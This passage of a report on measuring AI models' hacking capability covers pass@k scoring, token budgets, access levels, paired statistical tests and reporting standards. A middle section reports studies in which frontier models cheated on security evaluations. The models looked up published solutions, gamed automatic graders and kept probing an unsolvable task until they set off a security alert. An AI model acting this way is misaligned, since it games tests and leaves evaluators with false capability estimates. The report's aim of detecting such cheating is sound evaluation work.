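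Attempts may not be independent even when no one is defending the target. If a scaffold passes notes from one attempt to the next, later attempts may do better, as they did when Wei and colleagues' agent rewrote its own instructions. If the first attempt crashes the server and nobody restarts it, the rest will fail. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the pass@k estimate is stable only when testers make many more attempts than k. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

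A company that scans each new release once needs a tool that works every time, and pass@k does not measure that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a single task with success rate p. A tool that catches a certain flaw 90% of the time is almost sure to catch it at least once in ten scans, but has only a 35% chance of catching it in all ten.

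### OpenAI's pass@12 and pass@16 scores

OpenAI's system cards contain similar-looking scores that are calculated differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task and reports pass@12. It reports pass@16 for its cyber ranges and the average for a single attempt on CVE-Bench. The table applies all three methods to the same 16 attempts at one task.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Single-attempt average | pass@12 | pass@16 |
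|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | over 99% | 100% |

The pass@12 column uses Chen and colleagues' method, but OpenAI may use a different one. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI as recording pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If OpenAI picks the most successful 12 of the 16 rollouts, a single success always earns full credit, so its pass@12 is the same as pass@16.

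TechInformed reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the 76% is a true pass@12, the average success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 11%, if every task were equally hard, to 76%, if the model solved each task either always or never. The increase is still good evidence of progress, provided that OpenAI scored both models in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a single attempt would work.

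The choice of rule can also distort comparisons between publishers. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Under a binary pass@10, the range would have counted as solved. Irregular uses both approaches in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one suite at least once and averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench. Those figures alone don't show which suite was harder for the model, because the first doesn't penalize failed attempts.

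The rule for counting successes can change from test to test, even within one document. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer reported pass@12 for capture-the-flag tasks, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and the consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions.

### Budgets and cost

The number of attempts means little unless the size of each attempt is also known. No model in AISI's budget study succeeded on The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore have scored zero, while one attempt using the same total of 100 million could succeed. A vendor should state the token limit per attempt as well as the total.

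In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared their own penetration-testing scaffold with two others, allowing each at most 20 million tokens per target. They set no time limit because network delays vary too much. Anything a scaffold achieved after reaching the token limit didn't count. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed 47.7% of the steps, compared with 36.2% for PentestGPT-V2 and 34.2% for Claude Code.

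Equal token budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison between models from different developers. Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so Li and colleagues mainly compare scaffolds that use the same model. Sonnet 4.5 also cost more than ten times as much per token as the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. MazeRunner completed 39.6% of the steps with DeepSeek-V3.2, and a buyer with a fixed amount of money might do better with this cheaper model. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often each system gained control of an account per 100 million tokens, per $10 and per 1,000 minutes.

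If attackers can retry freely, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. A hypothetical model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs an average of $50 per success. One that costs $40 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $80 per success. The weaker model is cheaper for offline work, but the stronger one is better against a target that allows only one attempt.

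### Answers from outside the task

A model can also get credit for a task without doing the work the task should measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found in its own test records. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it, regardless of what the model intended.

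CAISI calls one form of this "solution contamination", in which the model finds information that reveals the answer and that it wouldn't have in the real situation. This information usually comes from the internet, where competitors publish solutions to old capture-the-flag tasks, but CAISI notes that it can also come from files that testers accidentally leave in the test environment. In training data contamination, by contrast, the model has already learned the answer before the test begins.

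Solution contamination is a form of unintended access, like the router error in Zero Energy. A published solution gives the model more information than the source code would. A tester may in good faith record a test as black-box when the model has already read a description of the whole attack.

CAISI's other category, grader gaming, is more relevant to scoring. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, some models produced the effect the automatic grader checked for without using the intended flaw. Such a result doesn't show that the model can exploit that flaw.

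#### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

In July 2026, researchers at Dreadnode, a company that sells a platform for testing AI systems in security work, published a much larger audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model had web access and one attempt per task, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The researchers repeated the test with a standard instruction not to cheat, and again with a severe one that threatened automatic failure.

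Without either instruction, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. The researchers found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. Excluding them left 132 passes, which lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models tried to cheat on at least one task.

| Passes out of 23 | All, no instruction | Clean, no instruction | Clean, standard instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
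| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Average of all models tested | 41.5% | 26.1% | 36.0% |

The original clean rate of 26.1% across all models underestimates what they could do honestly, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task alone. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes were clean, but it had nine clean passes once the standard instruction told the models not to cheat. Across all models, the clean rate rose to 36.0% with the standard instruction and 34.4% with the severe one. Compared with those rates, the original pass rate of 41.5% was about 5.5 to 7 points too high, rather than 15.

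The figures for single models are rough. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance. The changes for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the table are within that range, but those for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 are larger. The standard-instruction average leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most tasks under those instructions almost immediately.

#### Why earlier estimates were much lower

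CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench records. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite the Meerkat study, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). They say the true level is an order of magnitude worse than CAISI's figure, but several differences between the studies explain part of the gap.

CAISI's percentage is a share of all attempts, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times CAISI's. Comparing the original percentages directly would make it more than 100 times.

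CAISI also tested older models. Of the 11 it lists for this check, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved a Cybench task using an answer from the internet. Dreadnode's newer models had dedicated search tools, which probably made the answers easier to find.

The studies also counted different things. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the particular challenge or competition, even if the search found no solution. The model may therefore have achieved some of the 78 passes without using an outside answer. CAISI had people confirm each successful case and describes its figures as lower bounds because its review could have missed some.

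Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators may already have told their models not to cheat. That can't explain the 0.3%, because CAISI says its earlier Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up answers.

Rules do appear to affect cheating, judging by a comparison with AISI, whose tasks state what is allowed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's cheating rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. Dreadnode found that the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without an instruction, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. AISI's rate is between the last two, although the tasks were different.

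AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. Such attempts need not inflate published scores if reviewers catch them, and AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

Kouremetis and colleagues looked for similar checks in developers' documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate hacking ability, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. They may have audited them without saying so, but readers can't assume that.

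### Keeping outside answers out of the score

The most useful evidence is the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. Long transcripts take too much time to read, so CAISI has language models flag suspicious passages and people confirm them. These models were more reliable when given the task's intended solution. Dreadnode's reviewing model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added automatic searches and human review. Asking the tested model about its behavior is a poor substitute, because AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

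Telling models not to cheat takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough to prevent cheating. Dreadnode's severe instruction reduced cheating attempts from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5%, but eight models still produced at least one cheated pass.

Testers can also restrict internet access, though an attacker would have it. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it will let models install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests. It warns that overly strict rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. Li and colleagues barred information about the particular target. Their agents could read vulnerability databases and general documentation, but not a published solution for the machine under attack.

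Recent tasks make it less likely that a model learned the answer in training. Li and colleagues used ten practice machines released between February and April 2026, after the training data of every model they tested ended. But people soon post solutions to new machines too, and the researchers found at least two cases in which rival scaffolds had used a posted solution. They also got much weaker results from PentestGPT-V2 than its developers had published. They attribute the difference to the developers checking when official solutions came out but overlooking solutions posted by others.

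OpenAI's results on newer browser flaws show how much scores can depend on the choice of tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on flaws from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Memorised answers could explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI may have scored the two sets differently.

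Private tasks protect against models remembering solutions or looking them up, at least until the tasks leak. But outsiders can't check whether private tasks are fair. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample and keeping the other tasks secret.

When a model opens a forbidden source, testers have to decide how to score the run. Li and colleagues' MazeRunner rule counts only the progress verified before that point. Suppose a model completes five of 12 steps, opens a published solution and then finishes the other seven. Ordinary scoring would give it 12, and marking the run as a failure would give it zero. The MazeRunner rule gives it five, which may still be too low because the model might have completed more steps alone. A new run with the source blocked would better measure what it can do without help.

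### Tasks that nobody could solve

Scoring can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a task is broken, failing it is not evidence about the model's ability, and more attempts will not raise the model's pass@k on that task.

Epoch AI tries to correct for this by dividing a score by the highest score that seems achievable. It assumes a ceiling of 65% on ExploitGym, which raises Mythos Preview's score from about 17% to about 27%.

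Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to identify them, so it set the highest achievable score at 95%. It suspects the real maximum is lower because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model may crash the program through another flaw and receive no credit. When testers accepted any crash, the strongest models succeeded on at least 95% of tasks.

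Broken tasks also shrink the measured access gap. If 20 of the 100 tasks in the earlier invented example are impossible at both access levels, 80 remain. The model's 60 successes with source code are then 75% of the remaining tasks, and its 35 successes without source code are about 44%, so the gap is about 31 points instead of 25.

Evaluators can find broken tasks by running a known solution to each one in the finished test environment before testing any model. If a task has no known solution and every model fails it, evaluators should inspect it. They should not remove all such tasks automatically, because some are just hard and removing those would inflate scores. Once they have evidence that a task is broken, they should remove it for every model and report the removal.

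An impossible task can reveal cheating, because a model can pass it only by taking a shortcut. AISI once ran such a task by accident, when a configuration mistake made it unsolvable. The model kept looking for a way around the problem until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems.

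## Reporting results separately for each access level

Even after removing cheated passes and broken tasks, testers can mislead readers by omitting the access level or combining scores from several levels. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without source code, whereas CAISI gave models a copy of the target's code to study, so two CVE-Bench scores can come from quite different tests. Testers can avoid this confusion by publishing a separate result for each access level.

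### Fixing the levels before the test

1. Write down the question, the access levels and the most important comparison before the first scored run.
2. Choose the targets, and record which of them have a flaw that the model can reach at each level.
3. Run every target at every level with the same model version, scaffold, budget and number of attempts. Start each run with a fresh copy of the target and no notes from earlier runs.
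4. Have reviewers validate each claimed success without knowing the access level.
5. Publish one row per level and mark the other relevant levels "not tested".

The first step stops a tester from trying several levels and then publishing whichever comparison looks best. For a similar reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, asks developers to state whether they decided before or after running the test what a score would mean.

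Testers usually need some trial runs to get the prompts and tools working. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, but calls for the same scoring for all. The same approach suits access levels, where the prompt has to differ because the model gets different information, but the rule for success stays the same.

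The second step matters because some flaws can't be reached at some access levels. If an outsider can reach a flaw in only 30 of 40 applications, a model that solves ten from outside has solved 25% of all the applications but 33% of those it could have solved. The 25% is more useful for estimating the threat to similar applications, since real outsiders face the same limit, while the 33% better measures the model's skill.

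A tester can't always run the same target at every access level. The owner of a live system may allow only one test, or the first attempt may change the system permanently. The tester can instead assign targets to levels at random. The comparison is still fair, but it needs more targets because some of the difference between levels will come from one group of targets happening to be easier.

The targets also have to be hard enough that the level of access affects the score. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, that his agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. On such a benchmark, a model might score close to 100% at every access level, so the access gap would be close to zero even if source code made a large difference on harder targets.

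### A table with one row per level

The table below shows results from an invented test on 40 web applications. Every row uses the same model version, scaffold, choice of targets, rule for success and level of human help, if any. A full report would also state these details.

| Level | Information | Starting position | Defences | Safeguards | Budget per attempt | Attempts per target | Validated successes | False positives | 95% interval |
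|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Web address | Internet, no account | Standard, nobody responding | Off | 20 million tokens | 1 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 6 | 13–41% |
| User account | Web address | Internet, ordinary account | Standard, nobody responding | Off | 20 million tokens | 1 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 | 25–57% |
| Source code and live system | Web address and source code | Internet, no account | Standard, nobody responding | Off | 20 million tokens | 1 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 4 | 48–79% |
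| Source code and user account | Web address and source code | Internet, ordinary account | – | – | – | – | Not tested | – | – |
| Outside, with defenders | Web address | Internet, no account | Standard, with staff responding | – | – | – | Not tested | – | – |

The model had access to the live system in all three tested rows. The first and third rows therefore differ only in access to source code, and the first and second only in access to the account. The second and third rows differ in both, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of either.

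Listing the untested rows keeps readers from assuming that 65% is the most the model can do. The model might score higher with both source code and an account, and it might score below 25% from outside if staff cut off its connection.

In this example, the model claims at most one success per target. Six of its 16 claims were false when it worked from outside the target, compared with four of 30 when it had the source code.

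Pooling the tested rows would give 52 successes in 120 attempts, or 43%, but nobody who uses or defends against the model faces that mixture of conditions. The tester could also raise the pooled score to 53% by dropping the outside row, without changing the model.

A pooled score can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model X succeeds on 30% of targets from outside and 70% with source code, while model Y succeeds on 25% and 65%. X is better at both levels. But if a tester runs X on 80 targets from outside and 20 with source code, and runs Y on 20 from outside and 80 with source code, X's pooled score is 38% and Y's is 57%.

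Averaging scores across different skills causes a similar problem. Irregular gave separate scores for network attacks, exploitation and evading detection. Averaging the three would give 84% for GPT-6 Astra and 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but would hide that evasion improved by only one point.

#### Adding a simple baseline

Testers can add a row for a very simple system, such as an ordinary vulnerability scanner, at each access level. If the scanner solves eight of the ten targets that the model solved from outside, the model's 25% is much less impressive.

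*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case outside security. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks and beat one based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the grader accepted doing nothing as the right answer.

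The table should also count only validated successes. CVE-Bench's original grader gave credit for one type of database attack if a certain command appeared in the log, even if the database had never run it. This overstated performance by about 33 percentage points. The agents could also reach another server through a shortcut inside the test network, much as the router error in Zero Energy gave models access that AISI hadn't intended. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

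### Working out the access gap

The access gap for source code is 40 percentage points (65% minus 25%). To judge how likely a gap like this is to arise by chance, a reader needs the results for each target as well as the totals. The results for each target in the invented test are as follows.

| | Solved with source code | Not solved with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from outside | 8 | 2 |
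| Not solved from outside | 18 | 12 |

The exact McNemar test compares the two levels target by target:

1. The model had the same result at both levels on 20 targets (the eight it always solved and the 12 it never solved). These don't favour either level, so the test ignores them.
2. On the other 20 targets, the model succeeded only with source code 18 times and only from outside twice.
3. If source code made no difference, each of these 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
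4. The chance of two or fewer heads in 20 tosses is (1 + 20 + 190) / 2^20, or about 0.0002.
5. Doubling this to include an equally uneven result in the other direction gives about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the size of the gap is still uncertain. An approximate standard error is √(20 − 16²/40) / 40, or about 9 points, where 20 and 16 are the sum and difference of 18 and 2. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 22 to 58 points. Source code clearly helped on these targets, but a similar set of targets might show a gap half as large.

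Luck could explain why the model solved two targets only from outside. Source code could also have distracted the model, as the flaw descriptions in CVE-Bench apparently distracted AutoGPT. To find out, the tester should repeat the whole test at both access levels. Repeating only the two odd cases would be misleading, because results picked for being unusual tend to be more ordinary the second time.

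The evidence that the user account helped is weaker. Successes rose from 10 to 16 with the account, a gap of 15 percentage points. Suppose the model solved nine targets only with the account and three only from outside. The same test then gives 0.15, meaning a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If the model had instead solved six targets only with the account and none only from outside, the totals would be the same but the test would give 0.03. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a vendor publishes only the totals.

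Each extra comparison makes it more likely that a chance result will look real, which is another reason to name the main comparison in advance. Whether the intervals in the table overlap is also a poor test of a gap, because they were calculated as if each row were a separate experiment, when all three used the same targets.

### What small samples allow

In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The true success rate could be well above or below 30%. The usual exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would get three or more successes in ten attempts 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would get three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

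A later version of the model finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to the headline *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The interval for that rate is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's interval. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these twenty runs are weak evidence of it.

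Perfect scores are uncertain too. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs, but its true success rate there could be as low as about 74%. A model with success rate p solves all 12 with probability p^12, which is 2.5% when p is about 74%.

The same calculation matters for safety claims that depend on a model's failures. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 31%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, a tester would need 72 failures in a row. A developer who reports "no successes" should therefore give the number of attempts.

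### Why repeated runs are not new targets

The interval for Zero Energy describes repeated runs on one network, so it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve at least 74% of hardened company networks. More runs on the same network would narrow the interval but would not show how the model performs on others.

NIST makes the same distinction for benchmarks in its statistical guide AI 800-3. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of the guide, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without clear evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

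Suppose the tester in the invented example runs each of the 40 targets five times from outside, and the model succeeds in 50 of the 200 runs. The success rate is still 25%. Treating all 200 runs as independent would give an interval of about 19% to 32%. But if the model solves the same ten targets every time and never solves the other 30, the extra runs add no information about other applications, and the interval should stay at 13% to 41%.

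Most tests fall between these extremes. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per target and ρ measures how closely runs on the same target agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. With five runs per target and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200 / 3, or about 67, independent runs.

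Repeated runs still show how reliable the model is. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. A tester with several runs per target should average the runs for each target, then calculate the interval from those averages.

Different targets are also not always independent. If 15 of the 40 applications use the same faulty plug-in, finding that one flaw could produce 15 successes. The tester should group those applications when calculating the interval. The tester should also report how many distinct flaws the model exploited, as Anthropic did for its Firefox 147 test.

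### What current guidance asks for

STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) covers more of the table than the other public guidance does. It asks developers to report, in one document, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the tools and scaffold, the resource limits, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also asks for results under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer did not test any.

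Access levels would fit well among those alternative conditions, but none of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions access to a target. The omission is understandable because the first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which usually have no target to break into. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. A cybersecurity version should require developers to state what information and starting position the model was given for each result.

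Zhu, Jin and their co-authors introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in their paper on τ-bench and CVE-Bench. It focuses on whether a benchmark measures what it should. Its reporting items include statistical significance, the effect of known flaws, and comparisons with humans and trivial agents. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, and none satisfied every reporting item. Cybench, for example, reported human performance but not statistical significance. The checklist also covers keeping agents away from the answers, but it has no reporting item for what an agent legitimately knows about its target.

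In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding overgeneralised claims. The second recommendation would rule out presenting a result obtained with source-code access as if it came from an outsider. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the guide's three parts as setting objectives, running tests and reporting results, but does not mention access to a target.

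The international network's guidance deliberately leaves out tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. It says many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers evaluators to NIST's draft and Zhu and colleagues' checklist for the rest. Neither is designed around hacking tests, so following them may not prompt an evaluator to record the access level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a broader approach. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (the results also hold under real conditions) and reproducibility, according to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of these requirements mentions access to the target, but a developer would struggle to meet the last two without describing it. Others need to know what the model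 received to reproduce the test or judge whether the result applies to an attacker who has less.

Constantin reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. This process could help the government compare models at each access level, but it too lacks a public format that a company could use when reading a vendor's launch post.

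NIST's public projects from that month are more general. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing assessments of almost any AI system. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a second programme, which tests models on data their developers have not seen but starts with image analysis.

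STREAM's reporting criteria and NIST's statistical advice together cover most of the table, but a tester has to add the columns for information and starting position.

### The cost of fuller reporting

Testing at three levels costs roughly three times as much as testing at one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, testing 40 targets would cost $6,720 for one level and $20,160 for three, not including the cost of checking the results. A large AI laboratory can easily afford this, but it could be a serious expense for a university group or a small security company.

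Describing the conditions of a completed test takes much less work than running extra tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own example answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST reports that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, expect a standard format to reduce the time, effort and expertise that documentation requires. So the effort of running extra tests is not a good reason to leave out the conditions of the original test.

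A tester with little money can also run the additional levels on fewer targets. Testing all 40 from outside and a random 20 of them at each of the other two levels would take 80 runs instead of 120. The comparison between outside testing and testing with source code would then use only those 20 targets, so its interval would be wider. The international network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. For comparing access levels, a rough estimate of the gap is more useful than a precise score at one level, provided the tester publishes the interval.

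Time can limit testing more than money does. Outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a model before its release, and may only have time to test one access level. They should choose the one that best answers their question and mark the others "not tested". Developers have more time with their own models, so they have less excuse for skipping levels.

### What to keep secret

Publishing most of the table would give attackers little practical help. They already know that source code and passwords are valuable, so they gain little from learning that a model solved 26 targets with source code and 10 without it. A developer should still withhold working exploits, methods for getting past safeguards and the names of targets with unfixed flaws, because these could help attackers. Some details of a strong scaffold may also be too useful to release.

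Publishing the counts still carries some risk, because a very high success rate with safeguards off could encourage people to try to bypass those safeguards. However, developers already advertise high scores in their launch posts. Adding that the model had source code or faced no defenders would probably make the result less tempting to attackers.

The tester can publish the results for each target without naming the targets. A list of targets numbered 1 to 40, with a yes or no for each access level, gives readers everything they need for the paired test without revealing private tasks that the tester wants to reuse.

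McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving details that should stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies STREAM to three developers' reports, notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with outside organisations. Following the suggestion would add little work for them.

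A third party's statement about an evaluation is only useful if it specifies what they checked. "An independent expert reviewed our evaluation" could mean only that someone read a summary. A better statement would confirm that the reviewer saw the transcripts at every access level, reproduced a sample of the successes and found no unreported runs. It should also disclose any payment from the developer and whether the reviewer depends on the developer for early access to models.

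Developers could also use confidentiality as an excuse to hide poor results. A developer could publish the results from tests where the model had the source code and call the results from tests without inside knowledge too sensitive to release. An institute that has seen both can at least confirm that the unpublished results exist and say whether leaving them out makes the model look stronger or weaker.

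### Wording the result

Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* quotes AISI's summary of its April test, which limits the claim to small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". Its headline omits the access and the weak defences. Many people read only the headline or the first sentence, so the access level should appear there, not just in a table.

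These sentences all describe the invented test of 40 web applications.

| Badly worded | What is wrong with it | Well worded |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can hack 65% of web applications." | It leaves out the source code and extends the result to every web application. | "With source code and access to the live system, the model exploited 26 of 40 test applications (65%, 95% interval 48% to 79%)." |
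| "The model succeeds in 43% of attacks." | It pools three access levels. | "The model exploited 10 of 40 applications from outside, 16 with a user account and 26 with source code." |
| "Outsiders have only a 25% chance of breaking in." | It turns a capability score into a forecast about real attackers. | "With only a web address and one attempt per application, the model exploited 10 of 40 (25%, 95% interval 13% to 41%). Nobody responded to the attacks." |
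| "Source code makes the model 2.6 times as dangerous." | It confuses success with danger and hides the success rates. | "Source code raised the success rate on the same 40 applications from 25% to 65%, a gap of 40 points (95% interval 22 to 58)." |
| "A user account makes no difference." | It treats weak evidence of a difference as evidence that there is none. | "The model exploited six more applications with a user account than without one, but the difference could be due to chance." |

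A vendor could choose the first well-worded sentence for its launch post because it has the highest number. The sentence is accurate, but readers who want to know what an outsider could do with the model also need the result without source code. A fair summary would give both: "In one attempt per target, with safeguards off, the model exploited 26 of 40 test applications with source code and 10 of the same 40 without it. We did not test it against active defenders."

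Even a headline can include the access level: "AI model exploits 10 of 40 unguarded test sites from outside, 26 with source code".
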